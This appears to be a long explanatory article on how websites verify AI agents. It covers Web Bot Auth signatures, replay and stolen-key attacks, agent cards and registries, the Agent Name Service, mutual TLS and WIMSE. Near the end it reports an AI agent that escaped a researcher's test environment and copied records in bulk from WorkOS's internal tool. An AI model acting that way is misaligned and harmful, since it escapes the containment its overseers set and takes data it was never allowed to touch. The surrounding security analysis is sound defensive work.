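Browserbase, another remote-browser company, advertises that its identity partners let agents prove they are "human-authorized, and operating with consent". Its partner for Web Bot Auth is Cloudflare, and a Web Bot Auth signature can't prove either of those things, though Browserbase's other partners might provide that proof.

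### Copied signatures

Replay is most dangerous when an agent signs only the required minimum, because a copied signature then works for every page on the site. HTTPS hides the signature from eavesdroppers on the network, so a replay is most likely to come from someone or something with access to the decrypted request, such as an intermediary, a logging service or a person who has found a leaked log.

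DataDome's *Web Bot Auth* includes a sample AgentCore request whose signature could be reused for a different request. The agent asks for a product page, but the signature covers only the shop's host name and the address of the key. The signature's creation time is missing a digit, but with the most likely digit restored, the signature is valid for an hour. During that hour, someone with a copy of the headers could attach them to a login attempt at the same shop, and the shop would attribute the attempt to AgentCore.

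The sample does include a nonce, so a shop that records nonces could refuse the second use. A site that receives a million signed requests an hour, each with a 64-byte nonce, would have to store about 64 megabytes for one-hour signatures or 1.5 gigabytes for signatures that last a day. A large site can manage that, but all its servers have to share one record, or an attacker could use the copy once at each server. In August, Meunier and Major still recommended a nonce in every signature, but dropped that advice in September.

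Signing the method and path as well would prevent most of the harm. For bookings, where even an exact repeat of a request is serious, the site should also require a signed hash of the form data and a nonce that the site issues.

A signature that covers little is also poor evidence in a dispute. The airline can't forge the operator's signature, so it could show a court a signed booking as evidence that someone with the operator's key signed it. But a signature that covers only the host name shows that a key holder signed a message for the airline's site, and nothing about the booking. The airline should also keep a dated copy of the key directory, because the operator may later remove the key.

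### Requests credited to the wrong operator

A verifier that looks up keys by thumbprint alone, without the address, can credit one operator's request to another. It can make the same mistake if it handles the Signature-Agent header carelessly. The header may hold several entries, so an agent could sign the entry for its own address and add an unsigned one that names a famous search engine. A site that logged every entry would wrongly record a visit from the search engine. Meunier and Major therefore forbid verifiers to credit a signature to an entry it doesn't cover.

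One agent could also try to pass as many different agents. Suppose a site allows each address 100 requests a minute and counts `keys.json?1` and `keys.json?2` as separate addresses. An agent could then get a new allowance by changing the number at the end. Verifiers must ignore everything after the question mark when they record who signed a request.

When a list contains copies of operators' keys, a verifier may use a copied key to credit a request to an address only if the copied directory includes a signature made with that key. This rule stops people from listing keys they don't hold, but it doesn't prove that the domain published the directory. A forger could generate a new key, write a false directory for a famous domain and sign it with that key. The verifier therefore has to trust that whoever compiled the list fetched the directory from the real domain.

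### Stolen keys

A thief who obtains the private key can make new signatures instead of copying existing ones. The draft has no revocation mechanism, so the operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait for verifiers to refresh their copies.

Suppose verifiers store directories for 24 hours, as in the draft's example. A CDN fetches Tripfinder's directory at 8 a.m. on Monday. At 9 a.m., Tripfinder discovers the theft and removes the key from the directory. The CDN may keep accepting the thief's signatures until 8 a.m. on Tuesday, 23 hours after the removal. If verifiers fetch the directory at times spread evenly over the day, half of them will still accept the key at 9 p.m. on Monday.

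Session credentials can give the thief more time. If the thief signs a request just before 8 a.m. on Tuesday and the signature lasts 24 hours, a site could issue a credential that works until Wednesday morning. The site wouldn't check the key again during that time, so the thief could keep access for almost 47 hours after Tripfinder removed the key.

Short signature lifetimes limit how long a copied signature works, but they don't stop a thief who has the key, because the thief can sign each new request with the current time. Meunier and Major call short lifetimes the only measure that acts faster than waiting for verifiers to refresh, which is true for copied signatures. Short lifetimes also limit how long session credentials last, since these shouldn't outlast the signature. With five-minute signatures, the 47 hours in this example would fall to just over 23.

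All of these periods begin when the operator removes the key. If nobody notices the theft, the thief can keep using the key until it expires, provided that verifiers respect the expiry date. For a key like the one in the draft's sample directory, that could take thirty days. Operators can reduce that risk by replacing keys more often. They can also keep the private key in a separate signing service, so that a break-in on one agent's machine doesn't expose it.

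Replacing the key doesn't repair the operator's reputation, because the address stays the same. If the airline blocked tripfinder.example because of the thief's behaviour, Tripfinder still has to persuade the airline to lift the block.

### What researchers want agents to prove

Research on identifiers for AI agents began with broader aims. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worried that investigators might not know whom to investigate after an incident, and that people might not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with further information attached.

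A Web Bot Auth address normally covers many sessions, such as all those of one company's agent. This is precise enough for an airline that wants to slow down a crawler, but an airline investigating one suspicious booking would have to ask the operator which session was responsible.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed adding agent credentials to OAuth and OpenID Connect, two systems that let people sign in to one service with an account from another. There would be one credential for the user, another for the agent, and a third recording that the user has authorised this agent to act, and within what limits. The airline could then check whether the user had allowed the agent to spend $900, which an operator's signature can't show.

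*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends a similar combination to public services and established businesses. A service would check the operator's signature, then check that the person's permission covers this exact action and is still in force. Finally, it would apply its own limits, such as capping spending or asking the person to confirm again before anything irreversible. Those limits matter even when the agent has permission, because a hijacked agent may ignore the terms its user set.

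Engineers are still discussing what an identifier should identify. Flanagan describes a debate at a recent IETF meeting in San Francisco about the difference between a piece of software and a running instance of it. The distinction matters when an agent creates a subagent for part of a task, since the site may need to identify the agent, the subagent, both or neither.

More precise identifiers also threaten privacy. If Tripfinder gave every user a separate key, airlines and hotels could compare their logs and follow one person's plans from site to site. Flanagan is particularly worried about this tracking because an agent's requests can reveal what someone is trying to do, as well as which sites they visited. She points out that a site can confirm that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted it.

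### Identity and intent

Critics often object that knowing who runs an agent doesn't reveal the agent's purpose. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the web's new identity systems to knowing who is at the door but not whether to open it. DataDome gives the example of a verified agent that hoards a shop's stock so that human customers can't buy it. DataDome has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software that assesses visitors by their behaviour. But the example is sound, because the hoarding agent's signature would look like any other agent's.

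The objection matters because some firewalls let agents in once their identity is verified. AWS (2025), in *AWS WAF announces Web Bot Auth support*, said that its web firewall now automatically allows verified AI agents. AWS also signs requests for developers who use its browsers. Site owners who use the firewall can set stricter rules, but a hoarder may benefit wherever they keep the default.

Defenders of signatures can reply that a site can't punish bad behaviour unless it recognises the culprit next time. Meunier and Major's first objective is to let a site tell that it is dealing with the same party as before. If the airline blocks a hoarder's IP address, the hoarder can switch to another and look like any other visitor, whereas blocking a signed address takes away whatever privileges that address had earned.

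For this to work, those privileges must be worth keeping. Suppose the airline lets each trusted operator hold 100 seats at a time and each new address hold two. Tripfinder hoards seats, gets blocked and returns under a new domain, where it can hold only two. It would need 50 domains to hold 100 seats again. At $10 each, they would cost $500, which a determined hoarder might pay. The airline could also cap the total number of seats that new addresses hold, but this would make things harder for honest newcomers.

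The airline also has to notice the hoarding, and a signature doesn't help with that. It needs to watch what agents do, as DataDome recommends, and can then use signatures to connect the behaviour to an operator. This doesn't work if the signature covers too many parties. For example, blocking AgentCore's shared key would block thousands of developers for what one of them did.

The protocol also doesn't give sites a way to share their assessments of an agent. A hoarder that one airline has blocked can therefore visit a rival with a valid signature and a clean record, unless both airlines use a CDN or another service that pools this information.

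## How does a site find out who stands behind a key?

Cloudflare runs a crawler called Cloudflare Web Scanner, which checks which websites are live and what kind of content they hold. Its key directory is at an address that begins with `d7c111cd-310f-45a1` and ends in `cfdata.org`. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for Cloudflare Web Scanner Verified* lists that address next to the company's name, but a site owner who had only the address would struggle to guess the operator. The crawler's User-Agent header mentions Cloudflare, though anyone can copy that header.

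An unknown company's agent is even harder to identify. When tripfinder.example first visits the airline, the airline gets an address and a key, which are enough to recognise the agent next time, but it doesn't learn the operator's name, the agent's purpose or whom to contact if something goes wrong. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that operators now scatter these details across User-Agent strings, lists of IP addresses and documentation pages, so software has no single place to find them. Site owners who want to set rules in advance would also need to know the agents' addresses before the agents arrive.

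Guerreiro and colleagues at Cloudflare and Amazon propose a file in which each operator describes its agent (the Signature Agent Card) and a simple format for lists of agents. The latest version of their draft, 04, is dated 27 October 2026. The IETF working group has not adopted it, and several parts are still marked "TODO".

### What a Signature Agent Card contains

A card for Tripfinder's agent could look like this:

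```
{
  "client_id": "https://tripfinder.example/bot",
  "client_name": "Tripfinder",
  "contacts": ["mailto:agent@tripfinder.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://tripfinder.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "rfc9309-product-token": "Tripfinder",
    "rfc9309-compliance": true,
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "purpose": "flight search",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=2rps;max=10rps"
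  }
}
```

`rps` stands for requests per second, and RFC 9309 is the standard for robots.txt. The table covers all the fields in the draft, including those this card leaves out. The draft tells software to check only the card's address and the keys, but a site could make the other checks in the last column itself.

| Field | What the operator enters | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | The address of the card itself | The verifier, which compares it with the address it fetched |
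| `client_name`, `logo_uri` | A name and the address of a logo | Nobody, without evidence from outside the card |
| `client_uri` | A web page about the agent and how it handles data | A person can read the page but can't confirm most of it |
| `contacts` | Usually an email address | The site, by writing to it |
| `jwks_uri` or `jwks` | The address of the keys, or the keys themselves | The verifier |
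| `expected-user-agent` | The User-Agent header the agent sends | The site, by looking at the request |
| `rfc9309-product-token` | The name that the agent looks for in robots.txt | The site, by addressing a rule to that name |
| `rfc9309-compliance` | Whether the agent claims to obey robots.txt | The site, but only for its own pages |
| `trigger` | `fetcher` if a user starts each request, `crawler` if the agent works on its own | Only the operator knows for certain |
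| `purpose` | What the operator will use the data for | Only the operator knows for certain |
| `targeted-content` | The kind of content it wants ("Cat pictures", in the draft's example) | The site, roughly, from the pages requested |
| `rate-control` | How a site can slow the agent down, such as with error 429 | The site, by trying it |
| `rate-expectation` | How many requests to expect | The site, by counting |
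| `known-urls` | Pages or files the agent regularly fetches | The site, from its logs |
| `ips_uri` | The address of a list of the agent's IP addresses | The site, by comparing the list with the request |

A valid card shows only that whoever controls its address published it. Guerreiro and colleagues forbid software to treat the entries under `web_bot_auth` as verified behaviour. The name and logo deserve the same caution, because a swindler can write a famous company's name in `client_name` and link to its real logo. If a card names a well-known company as its owner, the site could look for the card's address on that company's own website, following the same logic as the two-step DNS check.

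Many publishers care most about the fields that a site can't check. A newspaper can count an agent's requests and see whether it follows robots.txt, but it can't see whether the operator later trains a model on the articles. The `purpose` field also has no fixed vocabulary yet, so one operator could write "search" and another "research assistant" for the same activity.

The draft also makes almost every field optional. A card fetched from its own address must contain `client_id`, but it can omit the name and the contact, and the draft lists no field for a company's legal name or postal address. The airline could therefore fetch a valid card and still not know whom to write to. A CDN can be stricter. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) says that the company requires a contact before it will verify a bot, in case the bot's requests suddenly fail or change in a way that causes errors.

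### The link to OAuth

Most of the field names come from OAuth, which uses "client" for an app that asks to use somebody's account. Traditionally, the app's developer registers with each service in advance, and the service issues a `client_id`, which is often a string of characters that means nothing to other services.

A separate IETF draft by Parecki and Smith, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, removes the need to register. The `client_id` becomes a web address, and the file at that address describes the app. A service with no record of the app can fetch the file and read the app's name, logo and keys. Web Bot Auth also has to work between parties with no prior relationship, so Guerreiro and colleagues reuse the same file and put everything specific to bots inside one extra object, `web_bot_auth`. OAuth software that doesn't recognise this object ignores it.

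Any existing Client ID Metadata Document is therefore already a valid card. If Tripfinder's agent also logs in to users' frequent-flyer accounts through OAuth, the company can maintain one file for both purposes. The example card that Cloudflare published in October 2025 was a key directory with descriptive fields added, but a card can now point to keys stored elsewhere. In that case, a verifier fetches the card and the keys separately. It must refuse redirects when fetching the card, and the `client_id` inside must match the requested address exactly.

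The September version of Meunier and Major's draft lets an agent point to its card by adding `type=cimd` after the address in the Signature-Agent header. In their October draft, however, Guerreiro and colleagues wrote that the protocol currently prohibits such additions and that they assume it will allow them. Meunier is an author of both drafts, so the contradiction is probably a matter of editing rather than a dispute. Until the drafts agree, an operator can't rely on verifiers to follow the link. If the agent sends only its domain, as in the default form of the header, the verifier finds the keys but no pointer to a card, and the site has to get the card's address from a list or from the operator.

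### Lists of agents

The proposed list, which the draft calls a registry, is a plain text file with one agent per line. Each line gives the address of a key directory or a card, and anything after a `#` is a comment. Suppose a travel trade association publishes this list:

```
# Booking agents that we have reviewed
https://tripfinder.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
https://farebot.example/bot
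```

Anyone can publish such a file, and each site chooses which ones to trust. Cloudflare compares these files to the community lists of IP addresses and robots.txt rules that site owners already import. It suggests that a curator could put a file on GitHub or send it by email. A file might cover search engines, academic crawlers or all known agents. Guerreiro and colleagues also allow private files that require a login, which would suit a company that doesn't want to reveal its customers.

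The format grew out of a problem with Amazon's AgentCore, whose customers share a signing key. If each customer gets its own key, CDNs will have to learn thousands of new addresses, and Cloudflare presents the registry as a way to do that. The registry would identify AgentCore's customers, who build the agents, but not the people who use the agents.

Software that reads a list tells whether each address leads to keys or to a card by checking the content type, a label the web server attaches to the file. If Tripfinder's server labels its key directory as ordinary JSON, the software will take it for a card, find no `client_id` and reject it. A small configuration mistake could therefore drop an honest operator from every list that includes it.

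A line can also contain a whole card instead of an address. The site then has to trust the curator for the card's contents, because it hasn't fetched the card from the operator.

### Combining two lists that disagree

Now suppose the airline also uses a list from a security company:

```
# Agents with no unresolved complaints
https://tripfinder.example/bot
https://cabinscout.example/bot
```

Both lists include Tripfinder, but one identifies it by its key directory and the other by its card, so a line-by-line comparison finds no entries in common. The airline's software should follow the card to the key directory before comparing the lists. It should also check that the card and the directory are on the same host, and that one company controls that host. Otherwise a stranger could publish a card with a false name and contact, point its `jwks_uri` at Tripfinder's directory, and so attach those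 details to Tripfinder's keys. The proofs in a signed directory wouldn't prevent this, because they don't cover the card.

Only the association lists Farebot, and only the security company lists Cabinscout. The format has no rule for resolving such differences. Cloudflare's demonstration for the Caddy web server loads several lists and checks each one separately, so the site has to decide how to combine the results. The airline could accept agents on either list, which admits all three, or require both listings, which admits only Tripfinder. It might be better to base the rule on risk, accepting one listing for fare searches, where a mistake would do little harm, and requiring both for bookings.

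The airline can't conclude much from a missing name. The security company may have removed Farebot after complaints, or may never have come across it, and the file looks the same in both cases. The format also doesn't distinguish a list of agents to admit from a list of agents to block. Only the comments, which software ignores, or the curator's website explain what a listing means.

### Keys copied from a list

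If a list gives only addresses, each site has to fetch the keys itself. For a thousand agents whose directories expire after a day, a site would make about one fetch every 86 seconds. For a million, it would make almost 12 a second, although it can wait until an agent visits before fetching that agent's keys. A curator might spare sites these fetches by distributing copies of the keys.

Meunier and Major let a site attribute a request to tripfinder.example based on such a copy only if the copy includes a directory signature made with the key in question. Otherwise, the site can attribute the request only to the holder of that key. The signature must also be unexpired, so that sites can't rely on an old copy indefinitely.

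The rule exists because a site that fetches the directory itself knows which host served the keys, but a site that uses a curator's file sees only what the curator wrote. The signature partly compensates by showing that the key's holder agreed to its use with that domain. Fetching directly is still safer because a dishonest curator can forge a directory for an invented key.

A CDN that fetches directories centrally and passes the keys to its own servers isn't redistributing them in this sense, and neither is a curator who lists only addresses. An operator that wants others to be able to use copies of its directory has to sign it. The protocol recommends signing but doesn't require it.

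Copies of a directory can also disagree. Suppose one list has the version of Tripfinder's directory signed on Monday, with two keys, and another has the version signed on Wednesday, with only one of them. Meunier and Major tell verifiers to use the newer version, even if they obtained the older one later, so the key missing from Wednesday's version no longer counts. Verifiers must also reject a directory signature dated in the future, which would otherwise override every genuine update until that date.

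### Four things called a registry

Engineers use "registry" and "directory" loosely, and two companies that each say an agent is "in the registry" may mean quite different things.

| What it is | Who maintains it | What it holds | What an entry means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key directory | The operator | The operator's public keys | The operator's domain publishes this key |
| Curated list | Anyone | Addresses of agents' keys or cards | The curator chose to include this agent |
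| CDN's private database | The CDN | Keys, labels and other records it uses to filter traffic | The CDN can recognise this agent |
| List of field names | The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) | Names such as `purpose` and `trigger` | Experts have accepted the definition of this field |

Cloudflare's instructions for operators mention a database of the third kind. An operator that submits a key already in the database has to supply a new one. Vercel, a web-hosting company, also maintains its own directory of bots and verifies them by IP address, reverse DNS or signature. Some companies also use "registry" for services that issue certificates to agents, but these work differently from all four.

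Guerreiro and colleagues ask IANA, which keeps the official lists of names and numbers that internet standards use, to start a list of the fields inside `web_bot_auth`. The list wouldn't include the agents themselves. Anyone who wanted to add a field would have to publish a specification, and appointed experts would check that it defined the format, didn't duplicate an existing field and discussed the privacy risks. They wouldn't check whether operators filled in the field truthfully.

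### The lists that exist today

Cloudflare has the largest list with a published count. It has called this catalogue of bots BotBase since July 2026, and its *More visibility into bot traffic with BotBase and Attribution Business Insights* (2026) says every bot in the catalogue also appears in a public directory on Cloudflare Radar. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* puts the number at "hundreds", and Beats's *CloudFlare Bot Directory* offers a downloadable copy with more than 500 entries.

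These totals include bots that don't sign. Radar gives a key directory address only for bots that Cloudflare verifies by signature. Cloudflare's API returns an empty value for the rest, so a site could filter the catalogue by this field to make its own list of signing agents. The downloadable copy is less useful for this because its documented fields don't include that address.

Much of the other information in BotBase comes from the operators. Laxman says that Cloudflare automatically tests an operator's IP list, reverse DNS or signature, while the operator declares what the bot does and how it uses content. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) notes that outside Cloudflare's network these declarations are only assertions.

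Cloudflare also said in an October 2025 post that Radar offered a list in the new text format for agents it trusts, but gave no address or number of entries. The sample in the post has three lines, for ChatGPT, a Cloudflare service and a test agent.

Fingerprint, a company that sells bot detection, publishes a smaller catalogue called the *Bot directory*. In late November 2026, it had about 130 entries and marked 16 of them as signed, including ChatGPT Agent, Manus and Browserbase. Another of the 16 was AgentCore, although Fingerprint had temporarily paused signature detection for it. The catalogue covers bots that Fingerprint can detect, whether or not it approves of them, so it includes a tool for attacking browsers and several for avoiding bot filters. A site would be making a serious mistake if it trusted every bot in the catalogue.

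Bot lists disagree about one of Cloudflare's own bots, the Radar URL Scanner, which examines web pages for security problems. Cloudflare Radar lists it as verified and gives the address of its keys. Fingerprint marks it as signed, and DataDome's *What is Cloudflare Radar?* rates the strength of its identification as high. But *What is Cloudflare Radar URL Scanner?*, from the bot directory Known Agents, says that the scanner publishes no verification method and that any program could claim to be it.

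A site owner can confirm that the scanner has a verification method by fetching the key directory and checking one of the scanner's signed requests. This doesn't show that the scanner belongs to Cloudflare, because the directory's address ends in `workers.dev`, a domain that Cloudflare also lets its customers use. The owner still needs Radar's entry to connect the address with the company.

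## How do certificates and agent name services differ from published keys?

In Web Bot Auth, Tripfinder publishes its own key and nobody has to approve it. Certificate schemes add a third party, the certificate authority, which checks something about the key's holder and signs a statement that ties the key to a name. Websites already prove their names to browsers this way. An airline that trusts the authority can check Tripfinder's certificate without fetching a key from Tripfinder.

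The value of a certificate depends on what the authority checked before signing it. The most common web certificates show only that the applicant controlled a domain name, and a verifier in Web Bot Auth learns almost as much by fetching the key directory from that domain. An authority can also check who owns the domain, withdraw a certificate if its key is stolen, and keep a public log of the certificates it issues. But the operator needs the authority's approval and may have to wait or pay for it.

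### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) issues certificates to AI agents and publishes information about them through DNS. It began with *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, a paper from May 2025. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) redesigned it in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an April draft that expired in October. On 10 November 2026, ANS became a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. The ANS specification now consists of seven documents. Agent Name Service's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still labels them as drafts, so parts of the April design may have changed.

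Courtney and colleagues start from a case that Web Bot Auth doesn't address. A payment agent is about to send $50,000 to another agent that handles a supplier's invoices, and must first decide whether that agent really belongs to the supplier. ANS is therefore meant to identify agents that answer requests as well as agents that send them.

### Registering an agent

Suppose Tripfinder wants to register version 1.0.0 of an agent at bot.tripfinder.example. The agent's name in ANS would be `ans://v1.0.0.bot.tripfinder.example`. Under the April draft, registration has five steps:

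1. Tripfinder generates its keys and applies to a registration authority. The application gives the host name, the version, a display name and at least one address where the agent accepts requests. It also includes the public key for the certificate. Tripfinder keeps the private keys.
2. The authority checks that Tripfinder controls the domain. It uses ACME, the automatic procedure by which many websites get their certificates. The authority issues a random value, Tripfinder puts it in a DNS record or in a file on its web server, and the authority looks for it there.
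3. The authority obtains two certificates. The server certificate covers bot.tripfinder.example and secures connections to it, like any website's certificate. The identity certificate covers the full ANS name, including the version.
4. The authority signs a record of the registration and sends it to a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. From then on, the authority can revoke the registration but not erase it.
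5. Tripfinder adds DNS records that show where to find the agent's description and its log entry, along with a fingerprint (a hash) of the server certificate.

GoDaddy, which sells domain names, runs a working version of this system. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents* says that if the customer bought the domain from GoDaddy, the company checks the customer's account instead of using ACME. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* lists the last two steps in the opposite order, so that an agent's DNS records exist before the log shows the agent as active.

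The first step is awkward for a simple crawler, which sends requests but doesn't accept any. Its operator would have to set up an address just to register the crawler.

The third step needs two certificates because industry rules forbid public authorities from putting names that begin with `ans://` in the certificates that browsers trust. A private authority therefore has to issue the identity certificate. Browsers and servers come with the public authorities' root certificates, which they use to verify the other certificates those authorities issue, but a site has to install the private authority's root before it can check the identity certificate.

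### Looking up an agent

Another company's software can find Tripfinder's agent by querying the DNS records at `_ans.bot.tripfinder.example`. It picks the record with the highest version number for the protocol it uses, then follows the address in that record to the agent's description. A second record, at `_ans-badge.bot.tripfinder.example`, leads to the log entry. The software can then check the agent at one of three levels.

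| Level | What the client checks | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate | No more than a browser learns from any HTTPS site |
| Silver | Also that the certificate matches the fingerprint in DNS | Protection if some other authority wrongly issued a certificate for the domain |
| Gold | Also the log entry | Evidence that the authority registered this certificate and hasn't revoked the registration |

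The level describes the client's checks, not the agent's quality, so two clients can reach different levels for the same agent. Silver also requires DNSSEC, a system for signing DNS records. Without it, the client falls back to Bronze.

For Gold, the client needs proof that the entry is in the log, but doesn't have to download the whole log. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. The log's operator signs the root. To prove Tripfinder's entry is there, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the client recomputes the root from those hashes and the entry. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. Altering an old entry would change the root, so anyone who kept an earlier signed root could detect it. GoDaddy describes its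 log as both "tamper-proof" and "tamper-evident", but only "tamper-evident" is accurate.

Courtney and colleagues let a client that can't reach the log continue with the Silver checks and record the downgrade. An attacker who can block access to the log can therefore force the client to use these weaker checks, unless the agent supplies its own copy of the log's proof.

The fingerprint in DNS covers the entire server certificate, so it changes whenever the operator renews that certificate. The draft lists no DNS changes for a renewal, so an operator who followed it exactly would fail the Silver check afterwards.

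### What the authority adds

Courtney and colleagues illustrate the need for ANS with an impostor who registers a domain resembling a supplier's and gets a valid web certificate for it. Basic ANS registration wouldn't stop this impostor. They control the lookalike domain, so they would pass the domain check, receive both certificates and appear in the log, and a client would rate them Gold.

The client has to require evidence about the company to catch the impostor. In ANS, an applicant can choose to supply a Legal Entity Identifier (an international code for a registered organisation) or a server certificate whose issuer has checked the organisation's identity. This evidence could also stop an operator from escaping a bad reputation by changing domains, because the code stays the same, but an operator who planned to do that would leave the code out.

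ANS is better than a key directory at detecting when a domain changes owners. The authority repeats the domain check at each renewal and each new version. If a different operator registers an agent at the same host, the authority must revoke the old registration. A monitoring service also tracks the domain's public ownership record, though many registrars hide the owner's details there.

Revocation is also faster, at least in principle. Courtney and colleagues want a revoked identity certificate to appear in the authority's published status information within five minutes, whereas a key removed from a Web Bot Auth directory can stay in use for a day. But the verifier has to check that status. A verifier that accepts any unexpired certificate gets no benefit and may be worse off than under Web Bot Auth, because the sample registration in the draft lasts seven months.

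Under the April draft, the version number in an ANS name proves only which version the operator declared, and when. The authority never examines the running code, and Courtney and colleagues leave ways of proving what code is running to future work. A supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly replaces its AI model can keep the old version number, and its certificate stays valid. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that ANS lets a business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version, which is much more than the draft promises.

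Sine also describes a hypothetical supplier that buys the purchasing agent its customers use, keeps the same software and domain name, and nudges the agent to recommend the supplier's own products. If the supplier bought the whole company that ran the agent, the domain's registered owner might not change either, in which case ANS would have no change to detect.

GoDaddy says on its page that registration leaves no uncertainty about who operates an agent "or what it actually does". The ANS project is more careful on its home page, saying that ANS only establishes identity and that each application decides what an agent may do.

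### What the authority costs

GoDaddy's page doesn't state a price, and Courtney and colleagues list the fee model as future work. The operator also needs a domain, which is why CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out the domain industry's commercial interest in these schemes. Still, an operator can put any number of agents on subdomains of a domain it already owns.

The draft's target for the authority's part of a registration is a median of under two minutes, and a software kit reduces the operator's part to one command. But every change to an agent's software, even a one-line fix, requires a new version and a new registration. The draft's target capacity is 1,000 registrations an hour, so a platform that updated 10,000 customers' agents at once could wait ten hours for the last certificate. In Web Bot Auth, the same platform could update its software without changing its keys.

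The authority can also refuse to register an agent, which leaves the agent without an identity certificate, and the rules for settling disputes over names don't exist yet. Under Courtney and colleagues' design, the authority may not act against an agent on a single outside monitor's report, and it must recheck the evidence itself. If the evidence holds up, it first hides the agent from directories, a reversible step, and only later considers revoking the registration. Courtney and colleagues also intend there to be several competing authorities, so an operator refused by one could try another.

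For now, GoDaddy takes registrations, issues server certificates and hosts the log. The draft warns that one organisation in charge of both registration and the log could forge entries without an independent check. The draft's main remedy is to post the log's root hash regularly on a public ledger that the organisation doesn't control. This prevents backdating, but the organisation could still add a false registration with the current date, and the domain's real owner would have to notice it.

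### Who uses ANS

*Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service for AI* (Sugue, 2026) lists eleven organisations that have contributed to ANS or adopted it, including Cisco, Salesforce and Cloudflare, which also backs Web Bot Auth. The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, another Linux Foundation project, can verify ANS identities, and a search tool called ANS Finder has passed the tests for a related standard. These are signs of interest from software makers, but they don't show how many agents have registered or how many sites check ANS identities. The software is also young, and CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found mock cryptography, included for demonstration, in the reference implementation.

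CircleID illustrates the need for agent identity with a break-in at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. On 30 October 2026, an AI agent copied records in bulk from one of the company's internal tools. The agent had escaped from a security researcher's test environment, and WorkOS learned whose it was only when the researcher wrote in. A certificate would have helped only if the agent had presented one, which an intruder has no reason to do. But if the test environment had attached a certificate to every outgoing connection, WorkOS might have been able to identify the agent's operator on the first day.

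DNSid is a narrower rival to ANS. It relies on one signed DNS record that the agent's owner publishes, whereas ANS also covers how other software finds the agent. DNSid comes from the domain company Identity Digital, which spun the work out in September as a company called Known.

### Client certificates and mutual TLS

When an agent registered with ANS contacts another agent, it uses mutual TLS to present its identity certificate while setting up the encrypted connection. TLS is the encryption behind HTTPS, and normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the site also requests one from the visitor, and the visitor signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key.

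Cloudflare proposed mutual TLS for agents in May 2025, alongside signed requests. Mutual TLS has some security advantages over signatures. The certificate covers everything the agent sends over the connection, including form contents, so nobody has to choose which parts to sign. A copied proof also can't be reused, because the opening exchange is different each time.

A site can't ask every visitor for a certificate, because a browser may then show people a confusing prompt to choose one. Cloudflare's proposal therefore included a flag that an agent could use to signal that it had a certificate.

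The larger difficulty is that the agent's connection ends at the CDN, which opens a second connection to the airline's own server. That server receives the CDN's credentials, not Tripfinder's, and has to rely on what the CDN passes on. With Web Bot Auth, the airline can repeat the signature check itself if the signed parts arrive unchanged.

ANS has this problem in both directions. If Tripfinder puts its own agent behind a CDN, callers will see the server certificate the CDN uses. If that isn't the certificate Tripfinder registered, the fingerprint won't match, and the Silver and Gold checks will fail.

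### Four ways to supply a key

A signed request can also carry a certificate, without mutual TLS. The proposed Signature-Key header would let a sender supply the key for its signature in any of four ways, which Pauly (2026) listed when asking the IETF's HTTP working group in February whether to adopt the draft:

- `hwk` puts the public key itself in the request. Nobody vouches for it, so a site can recognise the same key again but doesn't learn a name.
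- `jwks_uri` gives the web address of a set of keys, much as Web Bot Auth does.
- `x509` supplies a certificate, together with the chain of certificates that leads back to an authority.
- `jwt` supplies a signed token in which one party delegates to another. Tripfinder could use it to give each of a hundred machines its own key, without copying its main key to any of them.

The engineer Martin Thomson objected that allowing so much variety in one header would lead to incompatible software. An agent that sends only certificates and a site that accepts only web addresses could both follow the standard, yet the site couldn't verify the agent. Thomson suggested separate headers, and predicted that software would otherwise be compatible only within isolated groups that each used their own variant, or if one variant prevailed. Hardt (2026), who wrote the draft, replied by promising use cases for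 three of the four options. The certificate option was there because much existing infrastructure uses certificates.

Thomson's worry seems justified for the open web, where agents and sites can't agree on a variant beforehand. Web Bot Auth avoids much of the problem by requiring the web address.

### Identity tokens for software within organisations

Large companies have a similar problem inside their own systems, where programs constantly call one another. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) working group is writing standards for this. A "workload" is a running piece of software, such as the part of an airline's system that looks up seats.

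Each workload gets an identity token, signed by an issuer that the organisation trusts, which contains the workload's name and public key. Salowey and Sheffer (2026), in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures*, describe how the workload then signs its requests. They use the same IETF standard as Web Bot Auth but make stricter choices:

- The signature must cover the method, the target of the request and a hash of the body, if there is one.
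- The signature must expire within minutes. The one in their example lasts five minutes, against a recommended maximum of 24 hours in Web Bot Auth.
- Every signature needs a nonce, and the recipient should reject one it has seen before.
- The server can sign its response, and the caller can demand this. The caller then knows that nothing in between has altered the answer.

Salowey and Sheffer designed the WIMSE scheme to work when an encrypted connection ends at an intermediary. If the intermediary forwards a request under an internal host name, a Web Bot Auth signature fails. A WIMSE sender can instead state the intended recipient in a separate signed parameter, using a name both sides have agreed on. An intermediary that rewrites the path would still break the WIMSE signature.

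These rules suit programs whose owners know one another. The airline could accept tokens from a hotel chain's issuer after the two companies agreed to it, but it has no reason to trust the issuer of a company it has never heard of. The August 2026 draft lists one implementation, a proof of concept by the company Cofide.

### Signed cards in the Agent2Agent protocol

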